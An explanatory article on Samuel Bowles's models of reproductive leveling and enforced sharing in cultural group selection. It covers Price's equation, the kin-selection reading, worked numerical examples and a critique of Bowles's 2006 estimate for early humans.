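# Reproductive leveling and enforced sharing in models of cultural group selection

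## Why costly cooperation is hard to explain, and what leveling means

Reproductive leveling is any practice that reduces differences in reproductive success within a group. Examples include hunters sharing meat with their whole camp and societies allowing each man only one wife. Since about 2000, the economist Samuel Bowles and several colleagues have built mathematical models and computer simulations in which leveling helps explain why people make sacrifices for others who are not close relatives, an old question in evolutionary biology. In these models, leveling keeps generous people from falling far behind their neighbors, and competition between groups then favors groups in which generous people are common. The models belong to a wider body of work on cultural group selection, the spread of learned traits because the groups that have them win, grow, attract members or are imitated.

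### Why altruists lose ground

A person's payoff is material gain, such as food. Fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring, and the models assume that people with higher payoffs raise more children. An altruist gives up some payoff to provide a larger benefit to another member of the group. A non-altruist gives up nothing and still receives whatever altruists give. Feelings play no part in the definition. A man who hands over food resentfully is an altruist if he ends up with less than the groupmates who hand over nothing. Someone who gets all his food back the next week is not an altruist, however gladly he gave it.

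Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz (2002) give a simple numerical example in *The Co-evolution of Individual Behaviors and Social Institutions*. Everyone starts with 10 units of a resource. An altruist gives up 1 unit, and a randomly chosen partner in the group gains 2. If everyone is an altruist, everyone ends with 11, and if nobody is, everyone stays at 10. In a group that is half altruists, each person has an even chance of meeting one, which is worth 1 unit on average, so the altruists end with 10 and the non-altruists with 11. People in the model have offspring in proportion to their payoffs, so the non-altruists leave ten percent more, and the next generation contains fewer altruists.

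Changing the proportion of altruists does not help. In a group that is three-quarters altruists, an altruist ends with 10.5, which is more than anyone has in a group without altruists. But non-altruists in the same group end with 11.5, and the altruists' share of the group still falls. Selection works on relative fitness, so doing well matters only if others nearby do worse. The biologist George C. Williams emphasized this point in his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, and *Williams Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* explains that, as a result, traits that help an individual get ahead within a group are often bad for the group. Non-altruists tend to out-reproduce altruists in any mixed group, and this tendency is called within-group selection.

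Darwin recognized this difficulty in *The Descent of Man*. The historian Piers Hale's *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* recounts that Darwin was answering Alfred Russel Wallace, who had denied in 1869 that natural selection could account for human morality. Darwin wrote that the man ready to die for his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature", and that the bravest men would on average die in larger numbers than others. He suggested that people help because they learn that helpers get help in return, and because they crave praise and dread blame. These suggestions are sensible, but helpers who are repaid in food or standing are not altruists in the sense above.

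In the 1960s and 1970s, biologists came to accept two explanations for costly help. Help for close kin can spread because kin carry many of the same genes, and help for a partner can spread if the partner returns it. In *The Natural Selection of Altruistic Traits*, the anthropologist Boehm (1999) argues at length with this consensus. He accepts both explanations but asks about the help they leave unexplained, such as firefighters running into burning buildings or people assisting total strangers. How much help is left unexplained is contested, and Boehm concedes that motives in real life are so mixed that one can nearly always find a selfish reading.

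### Competition between groups, and the case against it

Darwin also argued that a tribe with many members who were "always ready to aid one another" would defeat most other tribes, and so the standard of morality would tend to rise. This is between-group selection, in which groups with more altruists survive, grow or attract imitators more than other groups do.

It can outweigh the losses inside groups, though this looks paradoxical at first. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, one with 80 altruists and the other with 20, so that altruists make up half of everyone. A generation later the share of altruists has slipped in both, to 78 percent and 18 percent. But the first group has prospered and now has 150 members, while the second has dwindled to 50. There are now 126 altruists among 200 people, or 63 percent. Altruists lost ground in each group and gained ground overall. (An equation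 that George Price published in 1972 separates the two effects exactly.)

The arithmetic depends on the groups being different to begin with, and the classical objection concerns this condition. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals regulate their own population density because restraint helps the group to survive. John Maynard Smith examined how likely that was in *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964). His best-known illustration is of mice living in haystacks. A single fertilized female founds each colony, her descendants breed there in isolation for a season, and then all the mice disperse and mix before new females found new colonies. Colonies of docile mice do well, but Maynard Smith assumed that if even one founding gene is for aggressiveness, aggressive mice will have completely replaced docile ones by the time the colony breaks up. Under that assumption,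 docility can survive only in haystacks where all the founding genes were for docility.

No model did more than the haystack model to turn biologists against group selection, according to ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 8*, part of an essay series sympathetic to the idea. The next essay, *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 9*, fairly objects that the model assumes docility is as disadvantageous within a group as it could possibly be, whereas altruists with only a modest fitness cost would decline slowly. The model shows what follows from this harsh assumption, but it does not prove that between-group selection is always weak.

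The general argument about migration is harder to dismiss. When individuals move between groups and breed there, the groups become more genetically alike. Once every group has about the same share of altruists, no group has an advantage for selection to act on. Population geneticists measure the remaining differences with F_ST, the share of total variation in a trait or gene that lies between groups rather than within them. Even about one migrant per group in each generation lowers F_ST enough to make selection between groups much less effective. Chance and mutation create new differences between groups, but Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz note that in most species they do so too slowly to offset migration.

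Boehm adds a problem of timing. Individuals die within a few decades, whereas a hunting band may last far longer, so many individuals die for each band that disappears. He writes that for some thirty years, the accepted view was that selection between groups is too weak to support altruism in any social mammal. But Wilson and Wilson, in *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, blame part of the theoretical disarray they see in their field on a reluctance to revisit the rejection of group selection. Bowles's *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism* (2006) estimates that early human groups differed enough genetically for lethal contests between them to account for altruism.

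### Institutions and how they travel

Unlike mice, humans have institutions, which matters for the migration argument. Institutions here are rules that nearly everyone in a group follows, that may differ between groups, and that people learn. Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz treat an institution as a convention, meaning that each person does best to follow it as long as most others do. A hunter who keeps his kill in a camp where everyone shares may be ostracized, while one who gives meat away in a camp where nobody shares gains nothing. Bowles and his coauthors assume, rather than derive, that sharing sustains itself in this way, although they suggest ostracism as one plausible reason.

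Conventions are hard to change one person at a time. Bowles (2012), in *Warriors, Levelers, and the Role of Conflict in Human Social Evolution*, contrasts them with tools and crops. A farmer can plant a better crop by herself and profit from it, but nobody can adopt a new marriage system alone. A convention changes when enough people reject the old rule at once, often despite resistance from those who did well under it. So institutions can last for a long time and then collapse quickly.

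Migration can erase genetic differences between groups while leaving differences in their rules largely intact, because migrants bring their genes with them but can learn new rules from elders, neighbors or anyone worth copying. A woman who moves from a camp that hoards to a camp that shares will probably start sharing, because that is now her best course, and the camp's rule survives her arrival. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, list further reasons why differences in rules persist, among them that people tend to copy whatever is locally common and to punish those who deviate. They also describe how the rules of successful groups spread: the groups grow and displace others, outsiders imitate them, or people leave failing groups to join them. They acknowledge that each of these routes also makes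 groups more alike over time, and that few studies have yet measured the balance between the processes that keep groups different and those that make them alike.

In simulations by Bowles and colleagues, altruism passes genetically and the sharing rule passes culturally. The classical objection still applies, since migrants bring non-altruist genes into altruistic groups. But a sharing rule can slow the decline of altruists within those groups, so the groups need a smaller advantage over other groups to make up the loss.

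### Two examples of leveling

Boehm reports that among many mobile hunter-gatherers, the best hunters willingly bring in game for the whole group, and unrelated families divide the meat with little bickering. Suppose one hunter in such a camp spends the day driving off a leopard that has been prowling near the children and comes home with nothing, while another ignores the leopard and kills an antelope. If each family ate only what its own hunter caught, the first hunter's children would go hungry. In a camp that shares, both families eat about the same, so the first hunter loses much less relative to the second by protecting the children.

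Nobody has to intend this as a reward for courage, since the camp would also share with him if he had been unlucky or had slept all day. The weakness of this arrangement is that people who are fed whether or not they hunt may hunt less. Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz allow for this by including in their simulations a cost to each group that rises with the amount it shares.

A rule of one wife per man levels fitness more directly. Where powerful men can marry several women, other men may have no wife, and reproduction is very unequal. Biologists call the degree of this inequality reproductive skew, and the rule reduces it. A man who ends up poorer than his neighbor because he helped defend the group can still marry and raise a family, and the neighbor cannot use his savings to marry a second wife. Wealth may still affect how many of each man's children survive, so the leveling is partial.

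The models represent partial leveling with a leveling rate, the share of each member's payoff that the group pools and divides equally. The rate runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In the half-and-half group described earlier, the altruists had 10 and the non-altruists 11. If that group pooled half of all payoffs, the altruists would have 10.25 and the non-altruists 10.75. This would halve the gap and leave the group's average at 10.5. Pooling doesn't add to the total, so members of a group of non-altruists would still have 10 each even if they pooled everything.

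### How the idea developed

The tribes Darwin described had no such rules, and the first biologists to take up his problem looked for ways to keep groups different from one another. According to Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz, J. B. S. Haldane suggested in 1932 that when a small tribe grows and splits, chance will sometimes leave one of the new tribes with a very high share of altruists. In 1975 William Hamilton added that the effect would be stronger if like-minded people stayed together in the split. Leveling addresses the same problem by reducing the differences among members of the same group.

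The biologist Richard Alexander argued in 1979, and again in 1987, that socially imposed monogamy levels men's reproductive opportunities and so makes them less competitive and more likely to cooperate. *The Biology of Moral Systems* (Alexander 1987) compares humans with social insects. Worker bees have little to quarrel about because they all reproduce through the same queen's offspring. Humans almost always insist on having their own children, and the largest human societies have moved toward giving everyone a roughly equal chance to do so. Alexander also counts graduated income taxes as leveling. His evidence is mostly correlational. Large, cohesive nations that send their young men to war also tend to enforce monogamy. He admitted that nobody yet knew how monogamy became the rule, and that he could not say why societies of intermediate size were often so unequal while small and very large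 ones were not.

Alexander thought that leveling held a group together against outside threats, but not that it helped genuine altruism to evolve. He saw morality as a system of direct and indirect exchange among people pursuing their own interests. The anthropologist William Irons objected in *How Did Morality Evolve?* that this made moral codes look too much like contracts, when they are partly coercive.

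Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz credit Christopher Boehm and Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, writing separately in 1982, with connecting leveling to the evolution of altruism. Biologists studying insects and other species already knew that suppressing competition within a group changes the course of evolution, and Boehm and Eibl-Eibesfeldt applied this to learned human practices. In his 1999 paper, Boehm argued that the egalitarian customs of hunter-gatherers had reduced differences within bands, increased differences between bands, and removed most of the advantage of free riders, who benefit from cooperation without contributing. He doubted that prehistoric warfare alone could have led altruism to evolve, because bands would have had to die out nearly as often as individuals.

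In papers from 2000 on, Bowles gave contests between groups a much larger role and built models to test whether contests and leveling together would be enough for altruism to evolve. In 2012 he wrote that war is neither sufficient nor necessary for this, since cooperative bands would also have survived climatic shocks better, though he doubts that altruism evolved without war. He also noted that forager bands, despite their leveling, were no match for the hierarchical states that later decimated them.

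A company that develops advanced AI is roughly in the altruist's position when it spends its own time and money on safety, because much of the benefit goes to everyone, including its rivals. Some proposals would narrow the gap between the winning firm and the others, for instance by sharing safety results or through a windfall clause, an advance commitment to give away part of any extremely large future profits. There is some precedent for extending the reasoning beyond foragers, since Bowles applies it to European nation states, and Richerson and colleagues count business firms among the groups on which cultural selection acts. But the forager models always have two levels, people who share within a band and bands that compete with each other. If AI firms are the members who share, it is not obvious what corresponds to the rival band.

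## How sharing payoffs changes the balance of selection

Price's equation measures selection within groups and selection between groups in the same units, so researchers can use it to work out how much sharing altruists need to become more common. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that the equation follows only from definitions of parents, offspring and fitness. It therefore holds for any population, but it predicts nothing until someone specifies who helps whom and how much fitness the helpers lose. The economist Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues consider it correct but vacuous, like a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs that explanation.

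### The two terms

Bowles and colleagues apply the equation to the altruist of the previous section, who pays a cost c so that a random member of the group gains a benefit b. For that case it reads:

w̄ Δp = V_B (b − c) − V_W c

Here p is the altruists' share of the whole population, and Δp is the change in that share over one generation. Average fitness, w̄, is in the same units as payoffs, and dividing by it turns differences in numbers of offspring into differences in shares. The variance between groups, V_B, is the average across groups of the squared difference between a group's share of altruists and the overall share. The variance within groups, V_W, is the average across groups of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), where pⱼ is the altruists' share of group j. This product is zero when everyone in the group is the same type and reaches its maximum of ¼ when the group is evenly mixed. F_ST is V_B divided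 by the sum of V_B and V_W.

The quantity b − c is how much better off the average member is in a group made up entirely of altruists than in a group with none. Multiplied by V_B, it gives the between-group term, the altruists' gain from living in groups that do well. The within-group term, V_W times c, is their loss from doing worse than their own neighbors. If all groups have the same share of altruists, V_B is zero and only the loss remains. If every group consists of one type only, V_W is zero, and no altruist has a non-altruist neighbor to fall behind. (Price's full equation also has a term for offspring that differ from their parents, for instance through mutation. Bowles and colleagues leave it out here.)

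### Adding the levy

Suppose an altruist has a payoff of a before any sharing. A non-altruist in the same group then has a + c, because he receives the same help on average and pays nothing. Call the group's average payoff m. If each member puts a fraction t of his payoff into a common pot and the group divides the pot equally, everyone pays in a different amount and draws out the same amount, tm. They end with:

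altruist: (1 − t)a + tm

non-altruist: (1 − t)(a + c) + tm

Subtracting the altruist's payoff from the non-altruist's leaves (1 − t)c, since tm appears in both lines and cancels. The group's average is (1 − t)m + tm, which is m again. So pooling shrinks the gap from c to (1 − t)c and leaves the group exactly as rich as before. In Price's equation only the within-group term changes:

w̄ Δp = V_B (b − c) − V_W (1 − t)c

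Even if a group pools everything, its altruists can only match their neighbors' payoffs, so where groups do not differ, pooling can at best stop the altruists' decline. Pooling also affects selection on other traits. Bowles points out in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism* that people differ in size, health and much else that affects their access to scarce resources, and that leveling weakens the link between all these differences and reproduction. For example, sharing meat slows selection for good eyesight in hunters as well as selection against generosity.

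Partial pooling can let altruism spread, but the group is still far from a single organism whose parts work only for the whole. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, argues that groups will appear designed to maximize their own fitness only if selection within them is more or less absent. His examples are groups of clones and groups in which competition between members is repressed. In the notation used here, repressing competition means a t close to 1.

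### Two groups of ten

Suppose there are two groups of ten people, one with 8 altruists and the other with 2, so that altruists make up half the population. Payoffs and reproduction work as in the earlier example. Everyone has a baseline payoff of 10, and each altruist gives up 1 unit to provide 2 units to a randomly drawn member of the group. Each person can expect 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units of help in the group with 8 altruists and 0.4 units in the other.

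| | Group with 8 altruists | Group with 2 altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Altruist's payoff, nothing pooled | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| Non-altruist's payoff, nothing pooled | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| Altruists' share of the next generation, nothing pooled | 78.5% | 18.4% |
| Altruist's payoff, half pooled | 10.7 | 9.8 |
| Non-altruist's payoff, half pooled | 11.2 | 10.3 |
| Altruists' share of the next generation, half pooled | 79.3% | 19.2% |

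The two groups earn 108 and 102 units, or 210 in all. Without pooling, altruists hold 103.6 of those units, so they make up 49.3 percent of the next generation, down from 50. If each group pools half of its payoffs, the group totals stay the same, but altruists hold 105.2 units and make up 50.1 percent. Their share still falls within both groups, but more slowly, and the group with most of the altruists grows from 50 to 51.4 percent of the population.

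Price's equation gives the same answer. Each group's share of altruists lies 0.3 away from the overall share of 0.5, so V_B is 0.09. V_W is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in both groups. Without pooling, the right-hand side is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07, and dividing by the average fitness of 10.5 gives a fall of about 0.7 percentage points in the altruists' overall share. With half pooled, the right-hand side is 0.09 − 0.08 = 0.01, and the share rises by about 0.1 points. The share stays constant when 0.16 × (1 − t) = 0.09, or t = 0.4375.

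That figure is as low as it is partly because the random member who receives the help may be the altruist himself. If altruists could help only other people, the break-even levy in groups this small would be about 54 percent.

The two groups in the example also differ much more than hunter-gatherer groups typically do. Their F_ST is 0.36, whereas the median of the genetic estimates for hunter-gatherers that Bowles collected in his 2006 paper is 0.076. With an F_ST of 0.076 and the same costs and benefits, altruists would break even only if groups pooled about 92 percent of their payoffs. Sharing that much would be hard to sustain, but in the models of Bowles and colleagues, groups with many altruists also have a better chance of surviving contests with other groups.

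The equation also covers only one generation at a time. It does not track how V_B changes as groups mix, compete and split, so Bowles and colleagues use simulation.

### When like meets like

Altruists also lose less if they interact mostly with one another, which Bowles and colleagues call segmentation. In their model, a fraction s of each person's interactions are with their own type, perhaps because like-minded families camp side by side, and the rest are random. An altruist meets another altruist with probability s + (1 − s)p, and a non-altruist meets one with probability (1 − s)p, where p is now the altruists' share of the group. These probabilities differ by s, whatever the value of p.

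Suppose s is 0.25 in a group that is half altruists. Altruists meet altruists 62.5 percent of the time and non-altruists meet them 37.5 percent of the time. The extra 25 percent is worth half a unit when help is worth 2, so it makes up half of the cost of helping. In general the altruist's payoff minus the non-altruist's is sb − c, and pooling multiplies this by 1 − t. If average fitness is set to 1, the altruists' share of a group therefore changes in each generation by:

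Δp = p(1 − p)(1 − t)(sb − c)

Biologists call this kind of formula a replicator equation. Because of the factor p(1 − p), the share of altruists changes fastest in an evenly mixed group and hardly changes when nearly everyone is of one type, so sharing and segmentation both protect altruists most in mixed groups. Neither changes the group's average payoff, because every altruist still loses c and someone in the group still gains b.

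Sharing and segmentation are substitutes, meaning that each reduces the payoff gap between altruists and non-altruists by less when the other is already strong. If the gap starts at 1, a levy of one half cuts it to 0.5, and so does segmentation of 0.25. Together they cut it to 0.25, so whichever practice a group adopts second removes only 0.25 instead of 0.5. Segmentation weakens the effect of a levy because a levy removes a fixed proportion of the gap, and segmentation makes that gap smaller. Sharing weakens the effect of segmentation because pooling payoffs gives the rest of the group part of what altruists gain by meeting one another.

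If s were greater than c/b, altruists would do better than their neighbors and would spread even without competition between groups. Pooling would then slow their spread, since a levy shrinks payoff advantages as well as disadvantages. Bowles and colleagues exclude this case to study the classical problem, in which altruists always do worse than others in their group. With b = 2 and c = 1, this means s cannot exceed one half.

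### Sharing, cheaper help and more valuable help

Sharing the proceeds of work is easily confused with reducing what helpers lose or increasing the benefit of their help, since all three can save altruism. A hunter who guards the camp's children from a leopard gives up time for hunting. If the camp divides another man's antelope, the guard's family falls less far behind, but the camp has no more meat than before. If good spears let him drive the leopard off in an hour, he has time left to hunt, so his family falls less far behind and the camp has more meat. If he stands where he can protect thirty children instead of ten, his help does more good, but he loses as much by giving it.

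In the two-group example, pooling 44 percent of payoffs, lowering the cost of helping from 1 to 0.72, or raising the benefit from 2 to about 2.78 would each be enough to break even. Pooling half of all payoffs and halving the cost to 0.5 both reduce the payoff gap within a group to 0.5. But the altruists' share rises to about 50.5 percent with the lower cost, compared with 50.1 percent with pooling, because the lower cost also makes groups with many altruists richer. Replacing c with (1 − t)c throughout the equation would be wrong, since with pooling the group as a whole still bears the full cost of every act of help.

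Like a levy, thanking the guard with an extra portion of meat leaves the camp's total unchanged, because his neighbors supply the meat. But unlike his share of a levy, the portion goes to him because he helped. If it covers his whole loss, he is no longer an altruist.

In models with contests between groups, the group benefit is mainly a better chance of survival. According to Bowles's 2006 paper, the size of b then hardly matters unless the group is small.

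### The kin-selection reading

Bowles and colleagues present their simulations as explaining altruism toward unrelated members of one's group. Several evolutionary biologists reply that members of such groups are related in the sense used in kin selection theory, and that the simulations are models of kin selection.

The argument rests on Hamilton's rule, which holds that help spreads when rb > c. Relatedness, r, is usually explained with family trees and is one half for full siblings, but it can also be defined statistically, as the amount by which an altruist is more likely than a non-altruist to have an altruist as partner. In the two groups of ten, altruists meet altruists 68 percent of the time on average, because most of them live in the first group, and non-altruists meet them 32 percent of the time. The difference, 0.36, is r, and it also equals F_ST. With a benefit of 2 and a cost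 of 1, rb is 0.72, which is less than c, so altruists become less common when nothing is pooled. Multiplying the shortfall of 0.28 by the total variance, 0.25, gives 0.07, the same loss as the two terms of Price's equation gave.

Bowles and colleagues accept this, calling their own condition "just another version of Hamilton's rule". With a levy, the condition becomes r(b − tc) > (1 − t)c. Their text gives the necessary r as (1 − t)c/b, which leaves out the tc on the left-hand side, although their diagram includes it. The omission makes leveling look stronger than it is, since the break-even levy in the example would be 28 percent instead of 44.

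Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection: Two concepts but one process*, made the argument against a different model, which Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak had published the year before. In that model, groups grow as their members reproduce and sometimes split in two, and when one splits, another dies out. Traulsen and Nowak held that this process was distinct from kin selection. Lehmann and his coauthors derived the same result with kin selection methods, then showed that a very similar condition holds for a more conventional life cycle. Help spreads if b/c is greater than 1, plus group size divided by the number of groups, plus the effective number of migrants per group. For twenty groups of ten people with one effective migrant each, the benefit must be more than 2.5 times the cost.

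The critics do not find the agreement mysterious. If most people stay where they were born, neighbors will tend to share more recent ancestors than two people picked at random from the whole population, so people who help their neighbors will be helping relatives even if they cannot name the common ancestor. Most of these neighbors would still count as non-kin in everyday speech. The critics' point does not make the altruism less costly, and it does not show that foragers recognize or favor their relatives.

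### When helping neighbors crowds out kin

Staying at home also has the drawback that relatives compete with each other. Suppose each group's territory can support only ten adults. An altruist's help may give a neighbor more surviving children, but those children will compete for the same ten places with the group's other children, many of whom are also the altruist's relatives. In 1992 the biologist Peter Taylor showed that in a simple population of this kind, the gain from helping relatives and the loss from crowding out relatives cancel exactly.

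If the two groups of ten must each return to ten adults after every generation, the more generous group cannot grow. The between-group term then disappears, and sharing payoffs cannot replace it. Altruists fall to 48.5 percent of the population without sharing and to 49.2 percent when half of all payoffs are pooled. Even complete pooling would only hold them at 50 percent.

Taylor's exact cancellation depends on his assumptions. Lehmann and colleagues note that some help can spread when generations overlap, even though it lowers the helper's own fertility. They also find that competition among kin does not stop help from spreading when whole groups compete against each other, as in Traulsen and Nowak's model. In his 2006 paper, Bowles assumes the harshest version of competition among kin, with every site already full. A group can then grow only by taking more territory, and altruism can spread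 only if it helps the group do so.

War can reduce competition among kin even when altruism has no effect on who wins. In *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism*, Micheletti, Ruxton and Gardner (2020) model groups that attack one another, after which people from the winning group compete for some of the places in the defeated group. Their rivals there are not relatives, so helping within the home group displaces kin less. In one example, each group attacks another with probability one half in each generation, attackers win half the time, and the winners take 40 percent of the places in a conquered group. About 12 percent of competition is then with non-relatives in other groups, which is enough that Taylor's cancellation no longer holds.

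The effect depends on the winners and losers mixing. If the winners took every place, they would again be competing only with their own kin, and selection would not favor help that did not affect the outcome of the war. In Bowles's contests the winners do take every place, so altruism can spread through them only by making victory or survival more likely.

Lehmann and Feldman had earlier used kin-selection methods to study traits that do affect the outcome, in *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery* (2008). In their model, a belligerent man makes his group more likely to attack and a brave one makes it more likely to win, each at some cost to himself. They found that selection for both traits can be substantial even in large groups, because men gain extra mates and women gain extra territory. They criticize simulations by Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi for not analyzing how group size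 and migration affect the result, but war favors costly bravery in both their model and those simulations.

### One condition, two causal stories

Most participants in the debate now agree that kin-selection and multilevel-selection accounting give the same condition for altruism to spread. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, attributes the difference between them to perspective, and Gardner concludes that decades of fierce debate were largely over nothing. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) calls the approaches complementary and says kin-selection models are usually used to identify the behavior that selection ultimately favors. The remaining arguments are partly practical. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner reply to a defender of group selection that kin-selection methods are more tractable and easier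 to apply to particular cases.

Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, rejects the claim that the two approaches are equivalent. He maintains that some group selection is not kin selection and that Hamilton's rule sometimes gets the direction of selection wrong. Much of the dispute depends on how b and c are defined. Gardner defines them as slopes of lines fitted to the fitness of a whole population, and with that definition the rule holds whatever the underlying payoffs are. If b and c are instead defined as the fixed consequences of a single act, the rule fails in some cases. Payoffs in the sharing models are additive, so both definitions give the same numbers, and this part of the dispute does not affect the arithmetic above.

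The two accounts give different causal explanations. In the group account, a camp that shares protects its altruists from being outbred by their campmates, and it does better than other camps because it keeps more altruists. In the kin account, sharing moves part of the cost of helping from the helper to his groupmates, who are more likely than outsiders to carry the same gene. A levy therefore changes Hamilton's rule by lowering the helper's own cost to (1 − t)c and the benefit to those around him to b − tc. Both accounts predict the same number of altruists in each generation, so counting them could not show which is better.

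In *Kin Selection, Group Selection and the Deep Structure of Human Cooperation*, Birch (2016) thinks that the debate has mixed questions about method with questions about causes. He suggests that kin selection and group selection differ by degree in how a population is structured, and that cultural evolution allows a parallel distinction between competition among stable, well-defined tribes and selection along looser ties of kinship. A sharing rule fits the tribal end of his scale fairly well, since a camp adopts or drops it as a whole. Foragers fit it less well, since recent work cited by Micheletti and colleagues shows that hunter-gatherers often move between bands and that couples may settle with either the husband's or the wife's band.

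## Contests between groups and the 2006 estimate for early humans

If foragers often move between bands, neighboring bands should be genetically very similar. Contests between bands could then spread altruism only if they happened often, if altruists greatly affected who survived, or if altruism lowered each altruist's fitness only slightly. Bowles tried to quantify these conditions in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, published in *Science* in December 2006. He combined a short model with estimates from genetics, archaeology and ethnography, and warned that the estimates concern conditions tens of thousands of years ago, for which there is very little direct evidence.

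### A contest for land

Bowles starts with a large population divided into groups, each on its own site. Every site is full, so the gain b − c does not make groups of altruists larger, as it did in Price's equation.

In each generation, a group faces a contest with probability k, which may be an attack by another group or a crisis such as a drought. The group survives with probability λ, which rises with its share of altruists. A group that fails disappears. A group that survives temporarily doubles in size to refill a vacated site, then divides in two.

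Call the normal size 1. The group stays at 1 if there is no contest, reaches 2 if it survives one, and falls to 0 if it fails. Its expected size in the next generation is therefore:

w = (1 − k) × 1 + kλ × 2 + k(1 − λ) × 0 = 1 − k + 2kλ

A typical group survives half of its contests, which gives an expected size of 1, so the whole population neither grows nor shrinks.

Bowles writes λ_A for the slope of the survival probability, meaning how much it rises when a group goes from no altruists to all altruists. The same change raises the group's expected size in the next generation by 2kλ_A, as a fraction of normal group size. If contests come once in seven generations (k = 1/7) and λ_A is ½, the increase is 2 × 1/7 × ½, or about 14 percent of normal size.

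That advantage takes the place of b − c in Price's equation:

Δp = V_B × 2kλ_A − V_W (1 − t)c

Altruists become more common if the first term is larger than the second. Dividing both terms by V_W and by 2kλ_A leaves V_B/V_W on one side, and since F_ST is the between-group share of all variation, V_B/V_W equals F_ST/(1 − F_ST). The condition is:

F_ST/(1 − F_ST) > (1 − t)c / (2kλ_A)

The left side measures how much groups differ. The right side is the altruist's loss after leveling, divided by the advantage that altruists bring to their group. Raising the leveling rate from one third to two thirds halves the right side, and so does doubling the frequency of contests. In this model, more sharing within groups can therefore substitute for more frequent contests between them.

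Without leveling, the condition matches one that Kenichi Aoki derived in 1982 from a different starting point. Bowles also modeled groups that can send emigrants to unoccupied land. Everyday help then makes a group grow again, and the condition becomes easier to meet. But if emigration were the only route and nobody pooled anything, an act's benefit would have to exceed ten times its cost in most of the populations he looked at.

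### Where the inputs come from

Nobody can measure λ_A for prehistoric groups, so Bowles tried two values. If λ_A is 1, a group of altruists always survives a contest and a group without altruists never does. If it is ½, which he considers modest, their chances of survival are three in four and one in four. If altruists are the people willing to fight, then with λ_A at ½, a group in which everyone fights would still lose one time in four to a group in which only half do.

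Bowles collected 13 estimates of F_ST from recent foragers, including circumpolar and Siberian peoples, the !Kung of southern Africa, the Aka of central Africa and Aboriginal Australians. They range from 0.007 to 0.170, with a median of 0.076. Most of the genetic samples date from before the mid-1970s. In 1950, the geneticist Sewall Wright guessed that F_ST among human groups would settle at about 0.02, low enough to rule out competition between groups as an important force.

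Estimating k took more inference. Few records follow a forager group for more than half a century, and annihilation is rare in them, so Bowles converted small gains and losses of territory into an equivalent rate of decisive contests. The territory of five hunter-gatherer groups grew or shrank by an average of 16 percent per 25-year generation. If winners grow to about 1.15 times their former size and losers shrink to about 0.85, the difference is 0.30. In a decisive contest, the winner doubles and the loser vanishes, so the difference is 2. The small changes therefore have the same effect as a 0.15 probability of a decisive contest in each generation, which Bowles rounded to one in seven.

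He also made a higher estimate of k that includes battle deaths. Assuming that losers die four times as often as winners, he calculated that winners lose 5 percent of their people per generation and losers 22 percent, which raises k to 0.215. He used the lower figure as his benchmark, so the benchmark does not include his estimate that warfare caused about 13 percent of deaths in archaeological samples and 15 percent in ethnographic ones. That estimate serves as evidence that war was common enough for the benchmark to be believable.

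The median band in the largest survey of hunter-gatherers had 19 people, of whom about a third would be of breeding age. Bowles supposed that five bands might fight as a coalition, which gives a breeding group size, n, of 32. He set the benchmark leveling rate at two thirds, based on how much food foragers share outside the immediate family, with one third as an alternative.

### An act that costs five percent

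Suppose an altruistic act lowers the altruist's fitness by 0.05 and raises another group member's by 0.05. The baseline fitness is 1, so before any leveling an altruist has about 5 percent fewer surviving children than he otherwise would. Because the loss and the gain are equal, the act doesn't change the group's total fitness in everyday life, and the group benefits only in contests with other groups.

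With an F_ST of 0.076, the left side of the condition is 0.076/0.924, or 0.082. If λ_A is ½, multiplying by 2kλ_A gives 0.0118, the largest cost that can remain after leveling. This is less than a quarter of the original cost of 0.05, so the group must pool at least 77 percent of payoffs. If λ_A is 1, the largest remaining cost is 0.0235 and the group must pool at least 53 percent.

Bowles's benchmark of two thirds lies between these figures, so altruism should spread if λ_A is 1 and fail if it is ½. Yet he reports that at this cost altruism spreads under the benchmark assumptions for both values. The difference comes from a longer version of the condition, meant for groups of limited size:

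F_ST/(1 − F_ST) > [(1 − t)c − b/n] / (2kλ_A) − 1/n

With n at 32, the required leveling rate falls to 64 percent if λ_A is ½ and to 32 percent if it is 1. The benchmark exceeds both rates, though it exceeds the 64 percent rate by only about two percentage points. The shorter condition above is the longer one with n set to infinity, and Bowles plots results for both conditions.

### Whether the terms in 1/n belong

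Bowles derives the extra terms by imagining that one non-altruist becomes an altruist. The new altruist loses (1 − t)c. He gains b/n because the help he gives goes to a random member of the group, who may be himself. He gains another 2kλ_A/n because raising the altruists' share of the group by 1/n makes the whole group, himself included, slightly more likely to survive.

A man deciding whether to change his behavior could reasonably count these things. But the within-group term of Price's equation measures the difference in fitness between altruists and non-altruists who live in the same group at the same time. They have the same chance of surviving a contest, because the group survives or is eliminated as a whole. They are also equally likely to receive help, so neither factor reduces the gap between them, which is still (1 − t)c.

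Bowles's longer version counts a group's better chance of survival twice, because the between-group term already includes it. Suppose every group has the same share of altruists and pools everything. Then everyone in the population has the same expected number of children, so the altruists' share cannot change. In the longer version, however, it rises by V_W(b + 2kλ_A)/n every generation. The increase is small with his values, at most 0.15 percentage points per generation if λ_A is ½.

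This objection follows from the definitions in Price's equation, not from a published comment on the paper. Bowles's supporting material is consistent with it, since his formula there for the change in a single group's share of altruists, −p(1 − p)(1 − t)c, has no terms in 1/n.

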